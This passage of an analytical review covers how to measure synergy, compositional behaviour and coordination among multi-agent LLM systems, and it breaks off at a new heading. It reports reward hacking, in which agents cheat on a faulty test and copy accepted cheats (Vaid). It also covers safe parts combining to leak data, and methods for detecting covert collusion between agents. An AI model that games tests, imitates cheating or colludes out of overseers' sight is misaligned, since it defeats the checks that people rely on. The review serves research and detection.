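A group without synergy can get a positive score on a short record, so Riedl compares each score with scores from shuffled data. The row shuffle exchanges guesses among the agents within each round. This keeps each round's sum intact but breaks the link between an agent and its own history, so it tests whether stable individual roles matter. The main text and appendix describe the column shuffle differently. In the main text, it shifts agents' records in time so that each agent's own pattern survives but no longer lines up with the others'. In the appendix, it swaps blocks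 of rounds for all agents at once, which keeps the agents aligned with one another but breaks the order of events, including each agent's own pattern from one block to the next.

### Results by prompt and by model

With GPT-4.1, about a third of groups showed significant pairwise synergy when tested individually, compared with the 5% expected by chance. The theory-of-mind prompt produced the fewest such groups.

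| GPT-4.1 | Plain | Persona | Theory of mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups with significant pairwise synergy | 37% | 44% | 18% |
| Macro criterion above shuffled data, *p* | 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 6.6 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.02 |
| Pairwise synergy, three categories, time trend removed, *p* | 0.0004 | 3.2 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.991 |
| Pairwise synergy, three categories, compared with simulated binary searchers, *p* | 0.999 | 0.896 | 0.025 |

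According to the project page, both the macro criterion and emergence capacity are significantly higher under the theory-of-mind prompt, but the paper's figures don't support that.

The effect measured by the macro criterion is small, despite the very low *p*-values. After Riedl removed time trends and subtracted the shuffled score, the median group scored 0.073 bits on a measure that can't exceed 1 bit here. Only 3.5% of groups were individually significant, which is no more than chance would produce. Riedl's joint test pools the evidence from all the groups, so it can show that at least one group departs from the shuffled data without showing that a typical group has much synergy.

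In the triplet test, about 20% of GPT-4.1 groups had a significant $G_3$. Under the theory-of-mind prompt, $G_3$ was lower than under the Plain prompt (*p* = 0.036), but $I_3$ was higher than under either other prompt (*p* < 0.001 for both). So any three agents carried more information about the group's next error, but less of that information required all three. Riedl interprets this as closer alignment on the shared goal, together with more stable differences between agents. A separate statistical model detected those differences.

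Even so, success rates were similar under the three prompts, according to the project page. Neither synergy nor redundancy predicted success by itself, but groups with more of both succeeded more often (*p* = 0.014 for the interaction). The estimated benefit of the theory-of-mind prompt through synergy was about 3 percentage points, with a confidence interval that just reached zero.

Riedl then repeated the experiment with four other models. The last two columns of the table below list the prompts under which the median score was significantly above its shuffled value (*p* < 0.05) after time trends were removed.

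| Model | Success: Plain / Persona / theory of mind | Pairwise synergy | Macro criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11% / 14% / 5.5% | Persona | Plain |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 53% / 59% / 61% | Persona | All three |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 60% / 75% / 71% | Plain, theory of mind | Persona, theory of mind |
| Qwen3 235B | 51% / 71% / 58% | All three | Persona, theory of mind |

Every model gave a positive result somewhere, but the two measures never picked out the same set of prompts. The smallest model, Llama 8B, failed in a way that shows how the measures can differ. In most of its groups, the agents overshot and undershot together, so three agents' guesses often predicted the group's error (a significant $I_3$ in 15.8% of groups, against 2% for GPT-4.1). Including the third agent's guess rarely improved the prediction, and only 2.6% of groups had a significant $G_3$. All five models date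 from 2025 or earlier, so the pattern may not hold for current ones.

### Objections to the measurements

Shared feedback is the most obvious alternative explanation. Every agent receives the same "too high" or "too low", so even agents that ignore one another will move together. Riedl therefore compared the real agents with a baseline of simulated agents that each follow a fixed binary search. Groups of simulated agents oscillate, and they succeed only when the target is divisible by the group size. When Riedl measured how far the real agents departed from this baseline, the macro criterion stayed positive, with a median of 0.110 bits. Pairwise synergy with three categories remained only under the theory-of-mind prompt.

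Riedl thinks that last result best isolates coordination. It deserves some weight because it reverses the order that the simpler comparison gave. But a *p*-value of 0.025 in one of three conditions would not remain significant after a standard correction for three comparisons. The baseline also removes only one kind of shared reaction, and ten copies of a model may have others, such as a shared tendency to round down.

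A stronger control would give ten agents the feedback recorded in another group's game. In the original game, all agents receive the same feedback, which depends on everyone's guesses and is the only way one agent can affect another. With recorded feedback, the agents would still share an input but could not influence it, so any remaining synergy would have to come from shared reactions to it.

Researchers also don't agree on how to measure redundancy, and the amount of synergy they find depends on the measure they choose. With two sources, the data give three quantities, which are the information from each source alone and the information from both together. The decomposition has four unknowns, so researchers have to define one of them. Williams and Beer define redundancy as the smaller amount of information that either source gives about each possible outcome, averaged over outcomes. *A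 Bivariate Measure of Redundant Information* (2012) argues that this definition doesn't fully capture the concept, and researchers have since proposed many alternatives.

The choice can change the answer a great deal. A popular alternative, minimum mutual information, sets redundancy equal to the total from the less informative source. For the machine with two alarms it gives 0.67 bits of synergy, twice Williams and Beer's figure. Riedl used it as a check and describes it as conservative about synergy because it tends to overestimate redundancy. For two sources, the arithmetic points the other way. Rearranging the decomposition gives

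$$\mathrm{Syn}=I(X_1,X_2;Y)-I(X_1;Y)-I(X_2;Y)+\mathrm{Red}$$

so anything that raises the estimate of redundancy raises the estimate of synergy by the same amount.

A more serious problem arises when the outcome is a pair, as it is in Riedl's pairwise measure. If two agents have no contact and each independently repeats its last choice nine times in ten, each agent's last choice gives 0.53 bits about the pair's next choices, and the two together give 1.06. Each last choice is informative only about the same agent's next choice, so the two have no information in common. Yet both definitions of redundancy depend only on the amounts of information, so they give 0.53 bits of redundancy. The formula above then gives 0.53 bits of synergy, although the agents have never affected each other.

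This may have inflated Riedl's results, depending on how the data were shuffled. Shifting the agents' records against one another would preserve each agent's habits, so the shuffled data would contain the same false synergy and the comparison would cancel it. Moving blocks of rounds for all agents at once would destroy part of those habits, so two agents with habits but no connection could pass the test. This is a concern for Qwen3, whose agents often got stuck in loops of reasoning. Riedl added a line to the prompt telling them to repeat their last guess if they kept re-evaluating it, and Qwen3 then produced by far the smallest *p*-values for pairwise synergy of the four additional models. Nobody has tested whether the added line was the reason.

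Sas and colleagues defend the method by saying that different redundancy measures tend to give qualitatively similar results in practice. The uncorrected macro criterion doesn't need a redundancy measure. In a check that used minimum mutual information and a different small-sample correction, Riedl still found significant pairwise synergy in 20% of GPT-4.1 groups, compared with 32% in the main analysis.

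Small samples also bias the estimate upward. Two agents with two categories each have 4 possible joint states, which makes 16 combinations of present and next state. A 15-round game has only 14 steps from which to estimate how often each combination occurs. With three categories there are 81 combinations. To limit this bias, Riedl used two categories in the main analysis, restricted the synergy measure to pairs and added half an observation to the count for every combination. Comparing real games with shuffled games of the same length also removes much of the bias.

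The correction doesn't remove all of it. Some groups' corrected macro scores were as high as 4.88 bits, although the criterion can't exceed 1 bit when the group's error has two categories. A score that high means only that the shuffled games scored far below zero. Medians are much less sensitive to such extremes than means, so the median of 0.073 bits is a better guide than the mean of 0.114 bits.

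Finally, Riedl ran no solo baseline. If the target can be any number from 0 to 500, a single agent that guessed the sum directly could always find it within nine guesses by binary search. The task is difficult because it is divided among ten agents that can't communicate. Riedl says the experiment is meant to test whether agents complement one another when they must work as a group, not whether teams beat individuals. The first question is reasonable and needs no solo baseline. But the results can't show that the group gained a new ability, since one agent could hit the target alone.

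### Synergy by design

Even a perfect measurement of synergy would not show how the synergy arose. An engineer who builds an exclusive-or gate knows what it will do, yet its two inputs carry fully synergistic information about the output. A bank can do the same with people by giving one manager a random string of bits and another the string that, combined with the first by exclusive-or, yields the vault code. Neither manager alone can learn anything about the code from their string, but together they can work out all of it. This synergy comes from the bank's plan and doesn't require the managers to react to each other.

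Group behaviour can also be emergent without synergy. In the experiments by De Marzo and colleagues, the agents' agreement on a letter is emergent in the narrow sense, but any one agent's final opinion is enough to identify the winning letter. Across many runs, the agents' opinions are therefore fully redundant about the winner, with no synergy.

The score also depends on how the investigator divides the system into components, and Rosas and colleagues stress that emergence in their theory is always relative to that choice. If an investigator counts the bank's two managers as one department, that one component has the code and the synergy disappears, although nothing in the bank has changed.

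Riedl's experiment falls between planned and unplanned synergy. In the theory-of-mind prompt, Riedl asked agents to consider who might be guessing higher or lower and to complement them, but didn't tell any particular agent to guess high. The agents had to work out from the feedback which of them should. An investigator has to read the prompt to judge how much of the resulting pattern was planned, because the guesses alone don't show it.

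## Compositional behaviour: complementary pieces of a task

Riedl asked agents to complement one another but left them to work out how. In many systems, someone decides how the agents' work will fit together before they start. For example, one agent writes the entry form for a website and another writes the database that stores the entries. Neither needs to see the other's code, as long as both use the same list of field names. The working website is a compositional result because someone assembled it from complementary parts, each of which one agent could make alone.

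Compositional behaviour differs from "compositional generalisation", a term used in linguistics and machine learning for the ability to understand or produce new combinations of familiar parts. A child who knows "jump" and "twice" can follow the instruction "jump twice" on first hearing it. This is an ability of a single learner, and researchers test it by changing the combinations the learner meets. To study compositional behaviour, they change which components are present.

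### Who divides the work

A person can divide the work directly by giving one agent the form and the other the database. A developer can write the division into a fixed workflow, so every task goes through the same steps. Or an orchestrating model can decide how to divide each new task and which component gets each part.

In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) compared designs of the last two kinds on questions that require combining several facts. In their fixed-role design, every question goes to the same four workers: two solvers, a fact extractor and a sceptic that looks for pitfalls. In their planner-led design, a model splits each question into ordered steps, and each worker passes a message to the next. In both designs, another model combines the outputs.

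An investigator checking a result against the plan first has to find the plan, which may be in a person's instructions, in program code or in a planner's messages. A planner's messages need the closest reading because the plan can change during the run. If the planner assigns all the parts at the start and never looks at the results, the division is as fixed as one made by a person. But if the planner reads one agent's draft and then gives another agent different instructions, the second agent is responding to the first through the planner. Agents may also divide the work among themselves, a possibility that matters for the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face.

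### Two safe agents and a forbidden result

Even a system assembled as planned can do something that tests of its parts did not reveal. Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, proves this for a simple model of capabilities. A capability is anything a system can do, and a rule specifies which capabilities together make another one available. In Spera's example of a travel-booking system, finding the best price requires all three of the customer's profile, a flight search and a hotel search.

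The closure of a set of capabilities $A$, written $\mathrm{cl}(A)$, contains $A$ and everything it can lead to. Computing it means applying every rule whose requirements the set meets, adding the results to the set, and repeating until nothing new appears. Spera counts $A$ as safe if its closure contains nothing forbidden.

The proof needs only three capabilities. Suppose $u_1$ is access to customer records, $u_2$ is the ability to send email outside the company, and $f$ is a leak of the records, which the company forbids. The only rule is that $u_1$ and $u_2$ together make $f$ available. Then

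$$\mathrm{cl}(\{u_1\})=\{u_1\},\qquad \mathrm{cl}(\{u_2\})=\{u_2\},\qquad \mathrm{cl}(\{u_1,u_2\})=\{u_1,u_2,f\}$$

An agent with only $u_1$ or only $u_2$ is safe, but the two together can leak the records. Safety is non-compositional in this model because combining two safe sets can produce an unsafe one.

The result depends on a rule that requires two capabilities at once. If every rule required only one, anything the pair could reach would trace back to a single starting capability, and the agent that had it could have reached the forbidden result alone.

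The proof doesn't involve messages, goals or actions. The pair's ability to leak the records is emergent in the broad sense, but the theorem gives no reason to think that the agents would coordinate to use it. Someone who wants to cause harm can also combine several models that each passed safety tests, so those tests do not show what someone could do with the models together.

### What the theorem assumes about real systems

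Spera's model assumes that agents who work together pool all their capabilities, which real agents may be unable to do. If the agent with the records can't pass them to the agent with email, the leak can't happen by this route. The model also assumes that each capability is permanently present or absent, and that each rule always works when its requirements are met. A real agent might fail, refuse or never try. "Unsafe" in the theorem therefore means that the forbidden result is possible. Spera lists uncertain rules as an open problem.

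Someone also has to write down the rules and the forbidden results. If these are complete, a computer can easily check a combination by pooling the capabilities and calculating the closure. But the check will leave out any rule that nobody thought of.

Spera examined 900 records of tool use from two public benchmarks and found that 42.6% contained at least one step that required several capabilities together. These steps were dependencies like the one in the price search, and most could be harmless, so the figure does not measure how often real systems contain a dangerous joint rule. A single team labelled the records, mostly with an automatic rule, and planned to repeat the work on two other benchmarks.

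Spera argues that better component design cannot fix the problem. This is true if components are tested only for whether they can reach the forbidden result alone, but a stricter test would work. If no agent may send email outside the company, no combination of agents can use the rule in the example, though this also blocks harmless email to outsiders.

The three-capability example disproves another theorem in Spera's paper, that adding a capability to a larger set never expands the closure by more than adding it to a smaller one. Adding $u_2$ to the empty set expands the closure by one capability, while adding it to $\{u_1\}$ expands it by two, $u_2$ and $f$. The proof of non-compositionality doesn't depend on this theorem, but the paper's guarantees for adding capabilities one at a time do.

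### Failures among separately approved parts

Software engineers have long called a similar problem feature interaction, in which features that work separately conflict when combined. Call waiting and call forwarding are a standard example. If a subscriber has both and a call arrives while the line is busy, call waiting should announce the call and call forwarding should send it to a different number. The exchange can't do both, although neither feature is faulty.

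In *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) looked for such conflicts inside a single AI agent. An agent's harness is the software around the model that determines what the model sees, remembers and can do. Some harnesses now update their own memory, prompts, skills and tools from experience. In the paper's example, a prompt update adds Bob to a group of authorised people, and a memory update adds a bank account to a list. An existing rule gives the group access to the listed accounts. Either update alone is harmless, but together they give Bob access to the account.

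For each test, the researchers took one user request and two updates to different parts of the harness. They ran the agent in four configurations: with neither update, with each update alone, and with both. A test was eligible only if the agent behaved safely in the first three configurations and neither update alone impaired its work on the task. The researchers counted a compositional failure if the agent broke a safety rule with both updates and the record of the run linked the violation to the combination. They used one model, Qwen3-32B. No attacker wrote any of the updates.

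| Benchmark | Tests with two updates | Eligible | Failures | Failures with three updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo (banking tasks) | 600 | 157 | 22 (14.0%) | 15 of 138 eligible |
| Agent-SafetyBench | 182 | 11 | 2 (18.2%) | Too few eligible cases |
| Agent Security Bench | 1,362 | 1,243 | 19 (1.5%) | 3 of 578 eligible |

Zhang and colleagues found 43 failures with two updates and 18 with three. In each of the 18, every smaller combination of the updates was safe, so a company that tested all the pairs would still have missed the failure.

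As the researchers note, the percentages do not estimate how common such failures are in deployed systems. All 600 banking tests used variants of one refund request and included the same tool update, so the 22 failures are closely related. A low rate could also arise by chance. If an agent broke a rule at random in 1.5% of runs, whatever its updates, about 1.5% of eligible tests would show the same pattern of three safe runs followed by an unsafe one. Requiring evidence from the run itself guards against this, but running each configuration many times would be a stronger safeguard.

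The number of combinations to test grows quickly with the number of versions. With three parts of the harness and $n$ versions of each, there are $3n^2+n^3$ combinations across parts, or 1,300 for ten versions. Instead of testing them all, Zhang and colleagues built a monitor that predicts which updates might interact and checks them only when a run brings them together. It left 2, 0 and 1 failures on the three benchmarks and checked between 20% and 34% of the agent's proposed actions.

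### The interaction contrast

The four configurations also allow a simple measurement. Let $f$ be the rate at which some outcome occurs. The interaction contrast is

$$f(A,B)-f(A)-f(B)+f(\text{neither})$$

It measures how far the combined effect of $A$ and $B$ exceeds the sum of their separate effects. $f(A)$ and $f(B)$ each include the rate that would occur with neither component, so subtracting both removes that rate once too often, and the last term adds it back.

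Suppose the two website agents together produce a working site in 60% of runs. Either agent alone manages it in 5%, and nothing happens when both are absent. The contrast is

$$0.60-0.05-0.05+0=0.50$$

The pair's success rate is therefore 50 percentage points higher than the sum of the separate effects. The agents may have achieved this without coordinating or communicating. Suppose the form agent gets its half right in 77% of runs and the database agent in 78%, independently of each other. Both halves are then right in 0.77 × 0.78, or about 60% of runs. The contrast is large because a website needs both halves. In Spera's example the agents do nothing at all, yet the contrast is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1, the largest value it can take when the outcome never occurs without the components.

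A negative contrast also doesn't show that the components got in each other's way. If two agents each solve a whole problem 60% of the time and their errors are independent, at least one succeeds in 84% of cases. The contrast is 0.84 − 0.60 − 0.60 + 0 = −0.36, only because the agents often solve the same cases.

The contrast also depends on how many attempts the lone components get. Suppose one run of the website pair uses as much compute as ten solo attempts. If each independent attempt has a 5% chance of success, a lone agent has a $1-0.95^{10}$, or about 40%, chance of succeeding at least once in ten. If a test can identify the working version, each solo rate becomes 0.40 and the contrast falls from 0.50 to −0.20.

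### Running the parts separately

A different experiment can show whether the components needed to respond to each other. The investigator fixes each component's input in advance, runs the components in isolation from each other, and joins their outputs by a fixed procedure. If the result occurs as often as in the original system, composition is enough to explain it. This test is inferred from the definitions of compositional behaviour and coordination, and is not an established one.

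For the website, each agent would get its original instructions and the list of field names. A script would then connect the form to the database. If the site works as often as before, the agents didn't need to communicate. If the original run had no list and the agents agreed on names as they worked, the separate versions may fail because one uses "email" and the other "contact address". The site could also work without a list because two copies of the same model happen to choose "email", in which case their shared training is a common cause of the match.

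Some parts can't start without another part's output. A tester, for example, needs a program to test. The investigator can give it a recorded program that the writer produced in an earlier run. The tester then has the input it needs, but the writer and tester can't adjust to each other.

Success in this test doesn't prove that the original components didn't communicate, since they may have exchanged messages that made no difference to the result. Failure may mean that the components adapted to each other, but it could also result from a one-way message, a planner's correction or a poor method of joining the outputs.

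An experiment by Sajjadi Mohammadabadi shows how much the method of combining information can matter. Five copies of a small model had to choose among four candidates. All five saw four criteria that favoured the wrong candidate, and each also saw two of six further criteria that favoured the right one. The copies were correct in 7.7% of cases when they answered separately and voted, and in 18.2% when they debated. A single copy that saw all the criteria was correct in 92.5%.

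The debaters rarely shared what they knew. Only 6% of cases had every agent mentioning both of its private criteria. When the experimenter replaced their messages with messages about other problems, accuracy was 24.8%, higher than in the real debate and close to the 25% expected from guessing. The replacement debates used more text, so the comparison isn't exact, but it doesn't support the idea that the content of the messages caused the improvement over voting.

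### One agent with the same budget

Even if a group's result is compositional, dividing the work may have been unnecessary. A solo baseline can show this, but the group's budget is easy to underestimate, because agents that discuss a problem have to reread each other's messages. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi calculates how many independent answers would use the same amount of text as a debate among $K$ agents over $T$ rounds:

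$$k=KT+(T-1)K(K-1)r$$

Here $r$ is the share of the text in a single answer's model call that the model writes rather than reads, and each debater reads only the others' latest messages. Five agents debating for three rounds make 15 calls, but by the formula they use as much text as $15+40r$ independent answers. In the experiment, such a debate on general-knowledge questions used as much text as about 22 independent answers, so comparing it with only 15 would have favoured the debate.

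Tran and Kiela matched the limit on thinking tokens, the units of text a model produces as it reasons before answering. The table shows average accuracy across four models and two sets of questions.

| Limit on thinking tokens | Single agent | Planner-led | Fixed roles | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 36.3% | 37.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 38.1% | 38.8% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 42.3% | 42.0% |

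The groups did better at 100 tokens, but Tran and Kiela discount this result because the models could hardly reason within that limit. At 1,000 tokens, the single agent led by three to four points. At 10,000, it matched debate and fixed roles, while the planner-led design still scored lower.

Tran and Kiela explain the pattern with a theorem from information theory, the data processing inequality. A message that an agent writes from its material can't contain more information about the answer than the material does. An agent that keeps the full material is therefore never at a disadvantage, provided it uses all of it well. Language models don't always do so, and when the researchers replaced 70% of the material with random words, the planner-led group outperformed the single agent. The study covers only text questions without tools, and the main comparison uses models from 2025 or earlier.

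Other comparisons also provide little evidence that multi-agent systems generally perform better. Across the published studies that Sajjadi Mohammadabadi audited, they averaged 5.1 percentage points below repeated sampling from one model and 1.2 points below a single agent with a matched resource. The second figure comes from only two studies, one of them Tran and Kiela's. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi calculated that leaving out Tran and Kiela's planner-led design changes their study's average difference from −0.7 points to +0.2, so the other designs were about as accurate as one agent.

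Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, tested tool-using agents, giving each design the same prompts, tools and computing budget. Their preprint, *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), covers 260 configurations on six benchmarks. Coordination helped less when a single agent was already good at the task, and working as a group seemed to bring a further disadvantage on tasks that used many tools. Groups without a central check also passed on more errors. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) reports that two models working together on programming did worse than one alone.

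These averages don't rule out gains on particular tasks. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi suggests that groups are most likely to help if their members hold different evidence, make different errors or have an outside check that rejects bad changes. A company may also divide work to limit what any one agent can do, for example by giving one agent access to customer records and another access to outside email. Accuracy comparisons don't measure this benefit, which is lost if the agents can pool their information and access.

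## Coordination: responding to one another rather than to the same thing

Agents that do the same thing at the same moment may not be responding to one another. They may have the same inputs or training, so a claim of coordination depends on how much of their behaviour these can explain.

### Two sellers and one signal

Suppose two pricing agents work for rival shops. A public signal, such as news of a shortage, appears in half of all rounds. Each agent raises its price with probability 0.9 after the signal and 0.1 otherwise. Each therefore raises its price in half of all rounds, and if they acted independently, both would do so in 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% of rounds. The actual share is

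$$0.5\,(0.9\times0.9)+0.5\,(0.1\times0.1)=0.41$$

The two decisions share about 0.32 bits of information, so a long log would clearly show that they are related, yet neither agent has seen the other's price. Both agents raise their prices in 81% of rounds with the signal and 1% of rounds without it, which are exactly 0.9 × 0.9 and 0.1 × 0.1. The decisions are independent once we know whether the signal was present, and the signal is the common cause of their association.

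An investigator should therefore compare the agents' behaviour in rounds with the signal separately from rounds without it. If both raised in 88% of the rounds with the signal, the excess over 81% would need another explanation. One agent might be responding to the other, or both might be reading something the comparison doesn't account for because nobody recorded it, such as a supplier's newsletter.

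Independence given the signal doesn't rule out coordination either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) describes two people who want to dine together but prefer different restaurants. Each gets a payoff of 2 for meeting at their preferred restaurant, 1 for meeting at the other and 0 for missing the other person. If they randomise separately, with probabilities that give neither a reason to change, each averages 2/3. If both follow the same coin toss, each averages 3/2. Game theorists call the second arrangement a correlated equilibrium, and traffic lights work the same way. Once the result of the toss is known, neither diner's choice gives further information about the other's, just as with the two sellers, but each diner follows the coin because the other does.

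Two friends who use a coin toss to choose where to meet for dinner can produce the same statistics as people who open umbrellas when it rains, but the people with umbrellas don't care what anyone else does. We can tell the two cases apart by changing what one person knows about the other. A diner who learns that the friend never saw the coin has no reason to follow it, whereas someone who learns that a neighbour hasn't noticed the rain will keep the umbrella up. For a pricing agent, the equivalent test is to add a line to the prompt saying that the rival did not receive the signal.

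### Copies of one model

Common causes are a particular problem with copies of one model, because the copies have the same weights and often most of the same prompt. The earlier examples of the ambiguous instruction and the matching field name "email" both involved common causes.

When agents respond to the same thing, the result can easily look like a group effect. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems with one faulty test, which they could pass only by breaking the rules. Working alone, 7% of agents cheated, compared with 33% in the first round in teams that shared a record of members' submissions. The record was still empty in that round, so no agent had seen another's work.

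The team instructions also contained an extra sentence saying that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Vaid found that 30 of 68 lone agents cheated when given that sentence, while 4 of 68 team agents cheated when given an empty record and no such sentence. These controls suggest that the first-round cheating came from the sentence, a common cause, rather than from the team, although the paper presents it as emerging spontaneously in teams.

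Anyone with access to a model can run it hundreds of times on the input an agent had before it interacted with the others, which is impossible with a human trader. Those runs show how often copies of the model would act alike without interacting, and only agreement above that level needs a further explanation. This works less well once the agents start conversing, because each agent's input then contains what the others wrote.

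### Imitation, convention and joint planning

Imitation requires influence in only one direction. In another of Vaid's experiments, all the agents had the sentence about acceptance, and the main model cheated 44% of the time when the record contained no accepted cheat. Adding one accepted cheat raised this to 96%. The agent that wrote the cheat didn't need to know about its imitators or adjust to them.

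Much of this effect didn't require a second agent. All 84 agents copied the cheat when the record presented it as a teammate's work, and 72 of 84 did when it presented the same code as their own earlier attempt. Models differ, however, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. Imitation becomes coordination when agents imitate one another, as they did in the groups that settled on a letter by following the majority.

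A convention is more demanding. The philosopher David Lewis analysed a convention, such as driving on the right, as an arbitrary, self-perpetuating solution to a recurring coordination problem, where people can benefit by matching their actions in more than one way. Lewis's conditions refer to expectations and preferences, but most have a behavioural counterpart. The tests in this table are inferred from his conditions and are not established tests.

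| Lewis's condition | A test on AI components |
|---|---|
| Everyone conforms | Count how often they do |
| Everyone expects the others to conform | Change the record of the others' behaviour and see whether the agent's predictions and actions change |
| Everyone has roughly the same preferences over the outcomes | Compare the agents' rewards, and check that their choices follow those rewards |
| Everyone prefers universal conformity if all but one conform | Show an agent a single holdout and see whether it tries to bring the holdout into line |
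| Everyone would prefer universal conformity to some alternative if all but one followed that | Show the agent a group that follows the alternative, and repeat the first and fourth tests |

Lewis also requires common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows these conditions hold, everyone knows that everyone knows, and so on without end. No experiment can check an endless series, but an experimenter can compare a notice sent privately to each agent with the same notice posted where all of them can see who received it. If the agents act differently in the two cases, their behaviour depends on more than the content of the notice.

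Some of Lewis's critics make the concept easier to apply to software. Tyler Burge argued that an isolated society whose members believe theirs is the only possible language still follows a convention, because its arbitrariness lies in the situation and not in what they think about it. On this view, an investigator needs to show only that the same agents could have settled on another option, which takes repeated runs from different starting points. Margaret Gilbert objects that Lewis leaves out the idea that people *ought* to conform. Investigators can observe part of this by checking whether agents complain about or punish those who don't.

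Conventions usually rest on past practice, but people can sometimes match their choices on the first attempt. The economist Thomas Schelling asked people where they would meet a stranger in New York without arranging it beforehand. According to the American Economic Association, they said they would wait under the clock at Grand Central Station at noon. Schelling called such an answer a focal point because it stands out as the natural choice.

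With copies of one model, a focal point is easy to confuse with a shared bias. Suppose a model asked to pick a number chooses 42 in 40% of runs, so two copies both pick it 16% of the time. When told to match a partner, it chooses 42 in 90% of runs, so both copies pick it 81% of the time. The copies can reach 16% without reasoning about a partner, but the increase to 81% depends on the instruction to match one.

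The experimenter can also relabel the options so that a different one stands out. Rojo Arjona, Sitzia and Zheng (2022), in *Overcoming coordination failure in games with focal points*, varied how prominent a label was to human players. More prominent labels improved coordination when the conflict of interest stayed constant, but not in games whose outcomes differed in inequality and efficiency. Agents with conflicting rewards might therefore fail a focal-point test even if they recognise the obvious answer.

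Joint planning is the most demanding case. In the philosopher Michael Bratman's theory, people share an intention when, roughly, each intends that they do something together and their individual plans for doing it fit together. Bratman (2008), in *Modest Sociality and the Distinctiveness of Intention*, concentrates on small groups in which no member has authority over the others, such as two people singing a duet. An orchestra with a conductor does not qualify, so worker agents that take orders from an orchestrating model would also fall outside this account, even if their outputs fit together well.

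Bratman (2022), in *A Planning Theory of Acting Together*, argues that the human capacity to plan one's own activities over time, with certain further elements, is enough for acting together. Plans have observable effects, which makes the theory easier to adapt to software. An experimenter could block one agent's share of a task and check whether its partner takes over the missing part or changes its own. For comparison, the experimenter would do the same to two agents whose separate tasks serve the same goal. A difference between the two pairs' responses would show that the first pair's plans depend on each other. It wouldn't show that either agent has intentions like a person's, but a claim of coordination doesn't require that.

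### Signalling without listening

Informative messages between agents do not prove that the agents are coordinating. In *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019) distinguish positive signalling from positive listening. Positive signalling means that an agent's messages are statistically related to what it observes or does. Positive listening means that a message changes what another agent believes or does.

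The researchers trained pairs of small neural networks on a game whose payoffs changed every round. Before acting, the agents could send each other a symbol. In the smallest game, the mutual information between an agent's message and its own next action was 0.202 (in natural-log units), compared with about 0.001 for random messages, so by this measure the agents were signalling their moves.

Lowe and colleagues then trained new agents with every message replaced by a random one before it arrived. The score was 0.198, practically the same, although no recipient could have used the original messages. The message and the action had a common cause, a single network inside the sender that produced both. Its internal layers had learned to sort situations by the action they called for, so the messages ended up sorted by action too. When the researchers used separate networks for messages and actions,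 the score fell to 0.028. Even with the channel intact, changing the message had almost no effect on the recipient's choice in 89% of test games.

Correlation can also miss communication. Suppose one agent always truthfully announces "left" or "right", and the other picks the best reply. The best reply is to match the announcement in half the games and to do the opposite in the other half. Over the whole log, each announcement precedes each reply equally often, so the mutual information between them is 0 bits. Yet every reply depends on the announcement. This is the exclusive-or pattern again, because only the announcement and the type of game together determine the reply.

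To detect such cases, Lowe and colleagues propose the causal influence of communication. The experimenter holds the listener's situation $o$ fixed, inserts each possible message $m$ in turn, and records how likely the listener is to take each action $a$. In bits, the influence in that situation is

$$\mathrm{CIC}(o)=\sum_{m}p(m)\sum_{a}p(a\mid o,m)\,\log_2\frac{p(a\mid o,m)}{p(a\mid o)}$$

Here $p(m)$ is how often the sender would use the message in that game, and $p(a\mid o)$ is the listener's average behaviour over those messages. In the left-or-right example, with both announcements equally likely, the message determines the reply in every game, so the fraction is 1 divided by 1/2, its logarithm is 1, and the influence is 1 bit. The measure detects this influence, which was not visible in the pooled log, because it compares messages within a game before averaging over games.

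A positive score is not hard to get. *Learning to Communicate with Strangers via Channel Randomisation Methods* (2021) calls positive listening a relatively weak demand, and a garbled message that confuses the recipient would meet it. The simplest version of the measure also covers only the next action. Influence from one agent to another doesn't show that they adjust to each other. A score of zero doesn't rule out coordination either, since agents can rely on a convention they learned earlier instead of the channel.

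### Four interventions

Each of the main experimental interventions rules out a different explanation.

| Intervention | If the pattern survives | If the pattern disappears |
|---|---|---|
| Give each agent its own random version of the shared input | That input does not fully explain the pattern | The pattern needed the shared input, though agents may follow it because others do |
| Remove the channel | The agents did not need the channel at that time | Receiving messages mattered, though their content may not have |
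| Edit the message | The edited part was not necessary | The edited part affected the receiver |
| Swap the partner | The response does not depend on that partner or on a private history | It depends on something specific to that partner or their history |

The experimenter would toss a separate coin for each of the two sellers to decide whether it sees the signal. If the signal were the only link between them, both would raise in 25% of rounds instead of 41%. A rate above 25% would point to another link, which could be a response to the rival's price or a second common cause.

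Removing a channel can disrupt agents even if its messages held nothing useful, because a neural network trained to expect messages may fail on unfamiliar input. For this reason, Lowe and colleagues warn against blanking out the messages and recommend training agents from scratch with and without the channel. That is rarely practical with a large language model, so it is better to substitute another message from the same sender, as Zhang and Emu did. If the behaviour persists without the original messages, the agents may still be following an arrangement they made while the channel was open.

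Editing the record that agents see gives finer control. Vaid showed agents an accepted cheat and, in one condition, added a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance. Copying fell from 96% to 68%, so approval mattered, but most agents copied the cheat even after its approval was reversed. The record also showed them a method that worked, which may explain much of the remaining copying.

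Replacing an agent's partner with another copy of the same model can help show whether the pair has a private understanding or whether any copy would behave the same way. Denamganaï (2026), in *Detecting Covert Collusion between AI Agents through Partner-Outsider Positive Listening*, replays a recorded prompt to a fresh copy of the partner's model. This outsider gets the same role and public history but not the partner's private instructions or memory. Because the two have the same weights, neither shared training nor the public record can explain why only the original partner reacts to a message. The method was designed to find private codes, but the same control can test any claim that two particular agents have an understanding. A pattern that also appears with the outsider may still be coordination, because agents can follow a shared convention without a private understanding, as drivers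 who have never met do when they keep to the right.

### Cheating and opposition among 100 research agents

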